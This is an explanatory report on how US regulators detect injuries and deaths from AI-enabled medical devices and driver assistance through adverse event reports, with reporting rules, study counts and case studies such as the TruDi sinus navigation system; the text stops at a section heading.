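# Detecting deaths and injuries from AI-enabled medical devices and driver assistance through incident reports

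## How a death or injury becomes a report

In adverse event reporting, companies, hospitals and members of the public tell a regulator that a product already in use may have hurt someone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports for medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports for cars that steer and brake by themselves some or all of the time. Both agencies can investigate a product and seek a correction, but they depend largely on other people to tell them that something is wrong.

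The FDA built its system for hardware such as stents and hip implants, but it now also covers AI-enabled medical devices. These use machine learning, meaning software that engineers fit to example data instead of writing it rule by rule. MedTech Dive lists speeding up imaging, sorting CT scans by urgency and finding possible heart arrhythmias as typical uses, and reports that the FDA authorized a record 331 AI devices in 2025. The agency's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries as of its September 4, 2026 update, 76 percent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). None of the listed devices used generative AI at that date, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA compiles the list by searching public authorization documents for AI terms, so a device can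 be missing because its maker described it in other words.

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The company can often show this with bench tests and stored patient data, without a trial on patients. Much of the work of finding harm therefore has to be done after the device is on sale.

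### From harm to action

Suppose a hospital uses software that reads CT scans of the head and moves those with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. One night the software does not flag a bleed. The scan waits three hours, and the patient permanently loses the use of an arm.

For the FDA to act on this, someone must first notice that the patient suffered a harm beyond the bleed itself. That is doubtful, because patients with bleeding in the brain often do badly, and nothing about the arm shows that an earlier reading would have saved it. Someone must then attribute the delay to the software rather than to a busy night, and that person or a colleague must tell the manufacturer or the FDA. An employee of the manufacturer must code the event so that others can find it, and an FDA analyst must read the report and link it to similar cases. Only then can the FDA question the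 company, warn hospitals or seek a change to the product.

Events are lost at each step of this chain, and the losses compound. Suppose that half of all events get through each of four steps (noticing, linking, telling and coding). Of 1,600 injuries, staff would notice 800, link 400 to the product, report 200 and code 100 in a way that an analyst can find. These numbers are invented, but they show why regulators may gain little by repairing a single step. Perfect coding would only raise the final count from 100 to 200. If staff recognize just one software miss in a hundred, no later deadline or form can raise the share that reaches an analyst above one in a hundred.

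The reported events are also not a representative sample, because some failures are easier to notice than others. A pump sounds an alarm when it stops, and a broken implant shows on an X-ray, but a wrong answer from diagnostic software looks much like a right one until someone checks it against what the patient turned out to have.

### Who must report, and by when

Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations sets out the legal reporting duties for medical devices. These apply to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient clinics and surgical centers. The deadlines below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

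| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or a kind of event the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
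| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 work days |

Doctors' and dentists' offices have no duty to report, and distributors need only keep records. Patients and individual clinicians may report if they wish.

In the example, the hospital must report the injury to the software company, not to the FDA. The hospital has ten work days to report, and the company then has thirty calendar days to notify the FDA, so the FDA may legally not learn of the injury until about six weeks after hospital staff first suspect the software. If they first suspect it at a case review six months after the injury, the six weeks start then. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to report to the FDA directly. More than 95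 percent of reports in the FDA's database come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines the terms that determine whether anyone has to report. A serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently impairs a body function or damages a body structure, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such permanent harm. The lost arm qualifies. A device has "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was or may have been a factor, and the definition expressly includes poor design, bad labeling and user error. The case would therefore still fall under the rules if the radiologist had relied too much on the absence of an alert from the software. This threshold is low, and the regulation makes reporting easier by providing that a report is not an admission of fault.

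However, neither the hospital nor the company has to report if it has information that would lead a qualified person, such as a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the injury. If a physician attributes the lost arm to the bleed rather than the delay, the case could go unreported. The hospital must keep the reasoning on file, where FDA staff may inspect it, but the case will not appear in the public database.

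Malfunctions are harder to identify in AI than in hardware. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including every claim on the label, or otherwise to perform as intended. A pump that delivers the wrong dose clearly meets this definition. But if a company claims on the label that its software finds 90 percent of bleeds, missing one in ten is consistent with that claim. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of a malfunction, and any fault would show only across hundreds of scans. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the FDA's usual categories of malfunction are a poor fit for problems such as software performing worse on a population unlike the one in its training data, or getting worse as the mix of patients changes.

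The gap matters most for near misses. If a second doctor had caught the bleed in time, the patient would not have been seriously injured, and the hospital would have had no duty to report. The company would have had to report only if it heard of the miss and judged it a malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

### Coding, reading and acting

A report consists of coded fields and a written account. The manufacturer marks the event as a death, a serious injury or a malfunction, then picks codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. With this many reports, an analyst looking for all the cases of one kind has to start from the codes. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, reports from July to November 2026 use the code for incorrect, inadequate or imprecise results 256,015 times, the code for an adverse event with no identified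 device or use problem 71,372 times, and "Computer Software Problem" 14,779 times. A manufacturer could reasonably put the missed bleed under any of these codes.

The public database is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes its fields, which include the patient's weight and the device's lot number but not whether the device uses AI. Researchers who want the AI cases have to take devices from the FDA's AI list and match them to reports by product code or authorization number, so they miss reports about any device the list omits. Counts can also miss events when manufacturers bundle several into one report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in which manufacturers had entered 11 percent of these summary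 reports as single events, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

The FDA's *MDR Data Files* hold about 304,000 device records for 2010 and 2.9 million for 2025. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the agency receives over two million reports a year, or about 8,000 each working day, and reviews every one. Reviewers working at that pace can sort and compare reports, but they can seldom establish what happened in a particular hospital, since often nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. If the device uses AI, analysts also have to determine whether the AI was responsible. Babic and colleagues distinguish between a death while using a device, a death due to the device, and a death due to its AI component, but the written account may not contain enough information to tell these apart.

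When a cluster of reports looks serious, the FDA can demand in writing that the manufacturer provide more information. It can also require the company to report every further event of the same kind within five work days. The usual remedy is a recall, which for software may mean only an update.

The FDA is also replacing the MAUDE database. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products, and planned to move MAUDE into it by the end of May. MAUDE's search page on the FDA site was still running in late July. The new platform should make reports quicker to publish and easier to search, but it does not help detect events that nobody reported.

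### Driver assistance and automated driving

NHTSA's Standing General Order, rather than Part 803, governs crash reporting for cars. NHTSA issued the order in 2021 and has amended it three times. It applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names.

The Society of Automotive Engineers rates driving automation on a scale from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2, the car controls both its steering and its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at all times. Carmakers have put Level 2 systems in millions of vehicles. Systems at Levels 3 to 5, including those in robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, are called automated driving systems and do the whole driving task. At Levels 3 and 4, they do so only within set conditions, such as particular roads or weather.

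The human is still driving when a Level 2 system is in use, but from Level 3 up the system drives. After a robotaxi crash, an investigator can examine directly what the system did. After a Level 2 crash, there is always a human who should have been paying attention, much as there is always a radiologist overseeing scan-reading software, and the driver's lapse can hide a system failure. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, the agency sets stricter reporting criteria for automated driving systems than for Level 2 systems, but a crash involving either is reportable only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

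Car crashes also drop out of the reporting chain at a different point. People usually notice a serious crash, but often they don't learn that the driver assistance system was on. A robotaxi records a lot of data and its operator usually knows of a crash at once, whereas many Level 2 cars are privately owned, record little and send even less to the manufacturer. According to NHTSA, the manufacturer of such a car may learn of a crash late or never, and its time limit for reporting starts only when it receives notice. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data may therefore report more crashes than a rival because it knows about more of them.

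### Counts, rates and signals

A few terms from the study of drug and device safety help in reading any of these records. Exposure is how much people use a product, for instance the number of head scans that a program reads in a year. The reporting fraction is the share of reportable events that somebody actually reports: if 100 patients suffer such injuries and the FDA hears of five, it is 5 percent. Leaving aside reports of harms that the product had no part in, the three quantities behind a count fit together as follows:

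reports = exposure × rate of harm × reporting fraction

A program that reads a million scans in a year and injures one patient in 10,000 causes 100 injuries. At a reporting fraction of 5 percent, the FDA receives five reports. If it receives ten the next year, it cannot tell from the count alone why the number doubled. Hospitals may have used the program on twice as many scans. The program may have injured patients twice as often, perhaps because a new scanner produces images unlike the ones in its training data. Or a lawsuit in the news may have prompted hospitals to report 10 percent of injuries instead of 5, an effect known as stimulated reporting.

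Regulators rarely have the usage data needed to turn counts of reports into rates. The FDA warns against using its reports to calculate adverse event rates, track changes in rates over time or compare devices, partly because events are under-reported and information on use is missing. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so its crash counts also lack a measure of use.

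Reports can still yield a signal, a pattern that suggests a new or growing hazard and calls for investigation. If three hospitals reported in one month that the same software version had missed the same kind of bleed, that would be a signal, even if no one knew how many scans the software had read. Investigation may turn up an innocent explanation.

Everything described so far is passive surveillance, in which the regulator waits for reports, as the FDA waits for the hospital and the software company to report the lost arm. In active surveillance, someone searches routine records or device data for harm. For example, a hospital might compare each month's unflagged scans with the patients' final diagnoses and count the misses, whether or not anyone had complained. Some programs fall between the two. Through MedSun, which began in 2002, the FDA works with over 300 clinical facilities to detect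 and understand device problems (FDA, 2026), but staff at those facilities still have to notice the event themselves.

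## What adverse event reports show about AI-enabled medical devices

Because MAUDE does not mark AI devices, every count of AI cases depends on which devices the researchers include and how they match reports to those devices. Several research teams and Reuters have published counts since 2023. Two teams found reports for only about one in twenty of the devices on the FDA's AI list, and many of the problems described in the reports could also have occurred in a device without AI.

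### How many devices have a report

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 691 devices that the FDA had authorized and listed as AI-enabled by July 2023. In November 2024 they searched MAUDE for each device's authorization number and found 489 reports, which concerned only 36 of the devices (5.2 percent). The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

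Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, instead searched MAUDE for the names of devices and their manufacturers. Of 903 devices authorized by the end of August 2024, they found reports for 52, or 5.8 percent. Searches by number and by name are prone to different errors, so their close agreement suggests that the true share of listed devices in MAUDE is not far from these figures.

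Ren and colleagues also searched field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a corrective action, from 18 European countries. The notices covered 25 AI devices that had no report in MAUDE, the American database. Altogether, 77 devices had a documented problem in at least one of the two sources, and searching MAUDE alone would have missed a third of them.

Lin and colleagues found at least one adverse event report for 7.1 percent of the devices authorized before 2021, but for 2.0 percent of those authorized since. This is weak evidence that the newer devices are safer, because they had been on sale for less time when the team searched and hospitals had probably used them on fewer patients.

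### A few products account for most of the reports

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 to 2023 to 943 adverse event reports from the same years. More than half of the reports concern just two products, a bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes by mass spectrometry and a DarioHealth home blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

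| Product type | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbe identification (bioMérieux) | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Home blood glucose monitoring (DarioHealth) | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| Analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries (HeartFlow) | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| All others (17 product codes) | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| Total | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

The paper's text describes an even stronger concentration, with fewer than five devices accounting for more than 98 percent of reports, compared with about 85 percent among devices without AI. That does not fit its own breakdown by product code, the three-letter label that the FDA gives each type of device. The four largest codes account for 776 reports, or 82 percent, and passing 98 percent takes twelve codes. The statement could be right if it was meant to refer to fewer than 5 percent of the devices, or about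 41. Even so, the reports are concentrated enough that any average across them mostly describes a few companies' products.

Most reports about the bioMérieux instrument say that it named the wrong microbe. The instrument compares a sample with a library of known profiles, and many of the errors seem to come from gaps in that library. A wrong identification can be life-threatening if it leads to the wrong treatment, but Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how often that happened. The reports about the glucose monitor mainly concern wrong readings, many of which the company attributed to user error, such as using expired test strips.

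Two of the 943 reports are coded "death", and both involve the glucose monitor. In each case a family member told the company that a user had died, and nothing in the written account suggests that the monitor contributed. The reports therefore contain no death that anyone clearly attributed to an AI device.

Malfunctions make up 91 percent of the AI reports, against 77 percent for devices without AI. This difference is weak evidence that AI device failures are less harmful, because the bioMérieux instrument accounts for more than a third of the AI malfunction reports, and a laboratory that reports a wrong identification may never learn what happened to the patient.

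### What went wrong

Australian researchers did the most detailed analysis of these reports, covering January 2015 to October 2021. They searched MAUDE for 508 devices that earlier publications had listed as using AI, and kept only the devices whose authorization documents or marketing described machine learning. This left 266 reports on 25 devices. Two researchers classified each report separately, then settled their differences. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that 16 percent of the 266 reports described actual harm, 9 percent a disruption to care and 4 percent a near miss. Most of the others described a hazard that could have hurt someone in different circumstances.

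In 82 percent of the 266 reports, the device had trouble acquiring data, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault. For example, scanner arms moved without a command, or a machine stopped in the middle of a scan. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports. The researchers attributed only 25 reports, about 9 percent, to errors in how the algorithm processed its data. These included wrong estimates of blood flow in the heart's arteries and insulin doses that were higher than expected.

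The researchers also separated faults in the device from problems in how people used it. Device problems accounted for 248 reports, and 33 of these (13 percent) involved harm to a patient. Use problems accounted for only 18, but 10 of these (56 percent) involved harm. In several cases, people having a heart attack used a home heart-rhythm recorder, which showed a normal rhythm. The recorder could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so the reading may have been correct. At least one user delayed going to hospital because of the reading.

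The reporting rules may explain part of this fourfold difference. They cover malfunctions that hurt nobody but could cause harm if they happened again. A user's harmless mistake is usually not a malfunction, so it needs no report. Most use problems in MAUDE would then be harmful ones, even if user mistakes were no more dangerous than device faults.

There is separate evidence that faulty AI can mislead people. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomized study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of AI. When the AI was systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them image-based explanations of its output did not significantly protect them. If a biased AI led to a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, the person filing the report might well record it as the clinician's error.

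*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, used a much simpler measure, counting reports that mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. It found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them, or about 8 percent, mentioned such problems. One was a complaint that an ultrasound program was mislabeling parts of the fetus. A mention of software does not show that the AI failed, since most of the code in a medical device is ordinary software. But a nurse who writes that a monitor missed an abnormal heartbeat may be describing an AI error without using any of these words. The true number of AI failures in these reports could therefore be higher or lower than 115.

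In 2024, researchers writing in *npj Digital Medicine* reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices to see how many contained enough information to judge whether the AI had contributed to the problem. In 108 reports (25 percent) the problem was possibly related to the AI, and 148 (35 percent) had too little information to tell. The AI could therefore have contributed in anywhere from none to 60 percent of the reports, depending on how many of the possible and unclear cases involved it. Reading the reports more carefully cannot narrow this range much, because they lack the necessary facts.

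Counting devices instead of reports also changes which problems appear most common. Ren and colleagues recorded which kinds of problem each device had, according to MAUDE or the European notices, so a machine with 184 reports of the same fault would count only once. Software problems were the most common, affecting 38 of the 77 devices. Problems of use affected 31, wrong or unexpected output 26, and mechanical problems 18, and a device could fall into several categories. Hardware faults dominate the Australian sample largely because one hardware product generated so many reports. Software looks much more important when each product counts equally.

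### What the reports leave out

Babic and colleagues checked how often four basic fields were blank or marked "no information" and compared the reports on AI-enabled devices with reports on medical devices generally.

| Field | Missing in AI reports | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
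| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73 percent figure may be too high. The paper lists 509 blank entries and 101 marked "no information" for that field, together 65 percent of the 943 reports. That would still be well above the 43 percent for devices generally.

The missing locations matter more for AI than for most hardware, because a program's accuracy can depend on the local patients and scanners. If ten hospitals report missed diagnoses, an analyst would want to know whether they use the same type of scanner or serve similar patients. When the location field is empty in every report, the analyst has to search the written accounts or ask the manufacturer.

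It is less clear that AI itself is the reason for the poorer records. Because so many of the reports come from two products, the gaps may mostly reflect the habits of two companies and their customers. Many reports about the glucose monitor start with a phone call from someone at home, and DarioHealth noted in some that the user refused to help with troubleshooting or never replied to follow-up questions. A company selling an ordinary glucose meter to the public would have the same difficulty. Babic and colleagues did not compare AI devices with similar devices without AI, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

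The codes for device problems do not single out AI either. The international coding system that Ren and colleagues used has 27 main categories, and the one for computer software covers both conventional programs and AI systems. A manufacturer that knew its AI had failed could choose this category but would have to explain the AI's role in the written account. StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, also notes that MAUDE has no mechanism for reporting failures specific to AI.

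A new code would still miss faults that show only across many patients, such as a high rate of missed bleeds. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that assigns each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The program greatly overestimates how common the disease is in the group, but no single patient's result proves a malfunction, because each patient was given a 20 percent chance of not having the disease.

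The same difficulty arises when a program gives different answers for two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way. Finding the fault requires comparing the patients, but an adverse event report describes only one event. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file quarterly updates describing changes in training data and conditions of use, and that these updates include checks for this kind of inconsistency.

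Some failures produce no event at all. If a program that sorts emergency patients gives poor advice, doctors may start to ignore it. Babic and colleagues point out that the doctors would have little reason to report this, since a merely unhelpful tool does not fit the usual idea of a malfunction. Other hospitals could then keep buying the program without learning of the problem.

### Why the totals differ

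The published totals differ widely, and the two most similar studies disagree by a factor of nearly two.

| Source | Devices searched | How reports were matched | Reports filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | FDA authorization records | 2010 to 2023 | 943 reports |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Authorization number | Up to November 2024 | 489 reports on 36 devices |
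| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Device and manufacturer name | Up to August 2024 | 52 devices with reports |
| Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News | 1,357 | Presence on the FDA's AI list | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 reports |

Lin and colleagues found far fewer reports than Babic and colleagues even though their search ended almost a year later, so the dates cannot explain the gap. Their list had 132 fewer devices, but most devices have no reports, so the effect on the total depends on which devices were missing. If only one team's search found the bioMérieux instrument, its 319 reports would account for 70 percent of the gap, and the two studies could agree on almost everything else.

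The device list is itself a source of error. Ong, Kale and colleagues, in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, note that the threshold for counting a device as AI-enabled is unclear. After examining the supporting documents for some entries, they doubted that all of those entries belonged on the list. The list is now more than twice as long as the version Lin and colleagues used.

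The Australian researchers left out blood glucose meters because they found no evidence in the authorization documents that the meters themselves used machine learning. In the study by Babic and colleagues, a glucose monitor accounts for 29 percent of all reports, half of the injuries and both deaths. The two studies would therefore give quite different counts of people injured by AI devices, and much of the difference would come from whether a glucose monitor counts as AI.

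Matching reports to products introduces further errors. An authorization number identifies a product precisely, but reporters often leave it out, so a search by number misses events. A search by name can find those events, but it also picks up reports about older versions that had no AI. The sinus surgery system in the Reuters investigation, for instance, had been on sale for about three years before its maker added machine learning. Ong and colleagues found that companies sell the same product under different names in different countries. This makes it harder to combine American reports with those from elsewhere.

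Finally, the number of reports can differ from the number of events. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, which inflates the total. Summary reports lower the total because each can cover several events, and Ren and colleagues found that 552 of their 903 devices were eligible for summary reporting.

### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of failure happen. Programs have missed abnormal heart rhythms and mislabeled images, and people have relied on devices for tasks the devices could not do. A hospital can use the reports to decide what to test before installing a product. But without data on how much each device is used, the reports cannot show how often a failure happens or whether one company's product is worse than another's.

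Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians received advice from a large language model. Reviewers checked 1,469 patient encounters and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8 percent.

But clinicians could reject bad advice, so 7.8 percent was not the rate of harm to patients. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure between clinics with and without the system, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to it. For most devices in MAUDE, researchers have neither the rate of wrong outputs nor the rate of harm to patients.

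Companies also differ in how readily they report. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, found 136 reports for radiotherapy planning software and 137 for the product code that covers HeartFlow's software. The maker of one radiotherapy program had itself submitted over 90 reports about small problems and resolved them all without a recall. HeartFlow regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives, in which the software missed a narrowed artery. A hospital that chose between products by counting reports would penalize both companies for looking for errors and disclosing them.

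A device with few reports can also have a serious problem. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a system that lets hospital staff monitor patients' vital signs remotely, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient was seriously hurt, but a patient could die if the same failure happened during a cardiac arrest. Many of the glucose monitor's 275 reports involve expired test strips or other user mistakes, so its much larger count is not evidence that it is more dangerous.

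Software updates also make it difficult to compare report counts over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 percent of the FDA-authorized radiology AI devices studied had received software version updates. Unless reports identify the version, an analyst cannot tell whether an update caused a rise in a product's report count.

### Products with no reports

Hardian Health looked only at stand-alone AI software and found ten product codes with no adverse event reports or recalls. These codes cover 244 devices, including programs for detecting cancers and broken bones. The largest group, with 83 devices, is radiology triage software, the same kind of program that missed the bleed in the earlier example.

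Hardian Health's count of zero is not quite right, at least for triage software. Babic and colleagues list two reports under that product code, one for a malfunction and one for an injury. Hardian Health may have missed them because it used a different database and its own matching method. Two reports would still be very few for a category with dozens of products.

These programs very likely make some mistakes. If a triage program finds 90 percent of brain bleeds, and a group of hospitals uses it on 10,000 head scans, 500 of which show a bleed, it will miss about 50 of them. Most of these misses should do no harm, because a radiologist still reads every scan and will often get to it in time. But across dozens of products and several years, at least some patients will probably suffer serious injury after a delay.

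Hardian Health considers whether nobody uses the products, whether they are completely safe, or whether manufacturers and users are not reporting problems. It rejects the first explanation because radiology departments have adopted AI quickly, and the second because even an algorithm with 95 percent accuracy is wrong 5 percent of the time. It concludes that people are failing to report errors they see. This is plausible, but some of them may not be breaking the rules. The rules may not require a report of a miss that a radiologist catches in time, as in the earlier example, and staff may attribute an injury to the patient's disease. Hardian Health did not survey hospitals or examine their internal records, so its analysis cannot show how much each of these reasons contributes to the lack of reports.

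In a letter of April 1, 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from premarket review, partly because of the limitations of postmarket monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency also cited the risk of false results and concerns that the devices' performance varies. It had received the exemption petition in October 2025, for products including triage software and programs that help to detect or diagnose disease.

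## Single medical cases and whether the AI caused the harm

Even a complete report of an injury can leave open what caused it. For an AI-enabled medical device, attribution comes down to three separate questions:

1. Was the device in use when the patient came to harm?
2. Did the device contribute to the harm?
3. Did the device's AI contribute, as opposed to its hardware, its conventional software or the people operating it?

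In the earlier example, triage software does not flag a bleed and the patient then loses the use of an arm. Hospital records can easily show that the software processed the scan. Whether it contributed to the injury depends partly on what would have happened without it. If the scan would also have waited three hours at a hospital without such software, the software failed to help the patient but did no damage. If the radiologist put the scan off because there was no alert, the software made things worse. Even then the AI may not be at fault, because a network failure could have kept part of the scan from reaching the program.

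Because the FDA's threshold for reporting is low, companies properly report some cases in which the device later turns out to have played no part.

### Deaths, missed findings and a mislabeled fetus

The two death reports for DarioHealth's glucose monitor show only that the people who died had used it. One death was unrelated to the monitor, according to a report from November 2018, and the other user had many health complications, according to a report from February 2019. Babic and colleagues consider both reports misclassified because the "death" code is meant for cases in which the reporter believes the device caused or may have caused the death. They suspect that companies sometimes choose the code based on what happened to the patient rather than what the device did.

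In January 2019, HeartFlow's analysis of a patient's heart arteries came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a thin tube is threaded into the heart. HeartFlow reported an injury, investigated, and attributed the false negative to an analyst's mistake.

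Babic and colleagues treat this as over-reporting because the software was not at fault, but that is debatable. According to NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, a human case analyst takes part in the mathematical modeling behind HeartFlow's results, and its advisory committee was therefore concerned about whether the results were reproducible. If the analyst is part of the product, the product gave a wrong answer and may have contributed to the harm, even though its AI did not. Babic and colleagues do not say what the analyst's mistake was, but if it was to accept an error that the software had made, the AI contributed too.

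Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, implanted under the skin, use AI to reduce false alerts. The company acknowledges that the AI can also misclassify real abnormal rhythms or pauses. According to the Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News, the FDA received at least 16 reports that the monitors had failed to recognize such events, but no report mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, and it had told the FDA that some came from "user confusion".

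Medtronic attributes those cases to display problems, which are problems with the device but not with its AI. The monitors missed 16 events according to the reporters, but one according to Medtronic. Outsiders cannot check the company's count because it declined to explain fully what had happened in each incident.

The most direct complaint about an AI concerns Sonio Detect, a program that labels fetal anatomy in ultrasound images. A report to the FDA called its algorithm "faulty" and said it associated fetal structures with the wrong body parts. Reuters dates this report to June 2025 in its text but to June 2022 beneath a quotation. The later date is almost certainly right, because the FDA received the application for the product in February 2023 and cleared the product that July, according to 510k Database's *K230365 Sonio Detect*. The report does not say that anyone was harmed. Samsung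 Medison, which owns the product, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had requested no action.

The case most clearly attributed to AI has no known injury, which is probably not a coincidence. Innolitics' *Sonio Detect* describes the program as an aid for use while someone is acquiring and interpreting the images. That person can see a wrong label next to the anatomy and ignore it, while someone relying on a heart monitor has no such chance to notice a missing alert.

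### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where the tips of their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. Before then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to the Reuters investigation.

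The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, from the nose. A surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

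Reports about TruDi rose about ninefold, from roughly 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years). Chance doesn't plausibly explain a rise that large. But if surgeons used TruDi in three times as many operations after 2021, and people reported three times the share of problems, the FDA would have received about 24 reports a year even if the device's safety had not changed.

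Use of the TruDi system probably did grow. The earlier period includes its first months on sale and 2020, when hospitals postponed much of their non-urgent surgery. A 2019 recall covered TruDi instruments sent to six states, and a 2021 recall covered instruments sent to 39. The recalls are only a rough guide to use, because they show where particular batches went and not how often surgeons used them.

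Stimulated reporting may explain another part of the rise. Both stroke patients sued, and at least one law firm has looked for more clients. Morgan & Morgan's *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?* tells people with complications that a defective TruDi system could be responsible and invites them to see if they qualify for help. The page is undated, so it may have appeared after most of the reports. Recalls can also prompt reports that the FDA would not otherwise have received. In September 2023, Acclarent wrote to customers about a fault and asked them to phone in any adverse reactions. The Reuters article came out in February 2026, too late to affect these figures.

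Publicity explains the increase in reported injuries less well than the increase in reported malfunctions. Even without news coverage, hospitals are more likely to report a stroke than a frozen screen, so publicity should mostly add minor complaints and reduce the share of reports that involve an injury. That share hardly changed, from one in eight to about one in ten. This is very weak evidence that the system became more dangerous, however, because the earlier period had only one injury.

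### Other faults in the same system

Acclarent and Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, have recalled TruDi products at least five times. The details below come from the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) and from FDA data in RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

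| Recall began | Product | Units | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 | Wrong calibration, so the screen shows the tip's orientation incorrectly |
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Wrong calibration, so the system may miss its accuracy specification |
| September 2023 | Software version 2.3.1, used with a curette | 141 | Screen shows the tip in the wrong place |
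| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Wrong calibration, so the screen may show the tip in the wrong place |
| October 2025 | Instrument adapters | 1,198 | Some combinations with the patient tracker may miss the accuracy specification |

Four of the five recalls concern hardware, and one of those came two years before the AI launch. The November 2021 recall began a few weeks after Acclarent had publicized its new AI features. The company warned that if a surgeon did not notice the error, it could lead to damage to the carotid artery, which supplies the brain and is the artery at issue in both lawsuits. The lot numbers appear to run from March 2019 to July 2021, so these instruments were probably made before the AI launch. A surgeon using one with the new software could have seen a wrong position for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

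The September 2023 recall further supports the view that the software was to blame. The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change", though it can revise such findings until a recall ends. The possible harms include a cerebrospinal fluid leak and damage to the base of the skull, both of which also appear in the injury reports. However, the FDA's notice does not mention machine learning. It also concerns a curette, a scraping instrument, whereas both lawsuits concern procedures in which the surgeon inflated a balloon to widen the sinus opening.

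The FDA's *TPLC* page for this type of device lists clearances for seven manufacturers, but four of the five recalls it lists are for TruDi products. Accuracy seems to have been a recurring problem for this product line, although a company that is quick to recall its products would also have more recalls.

### What the AI does in TruDi

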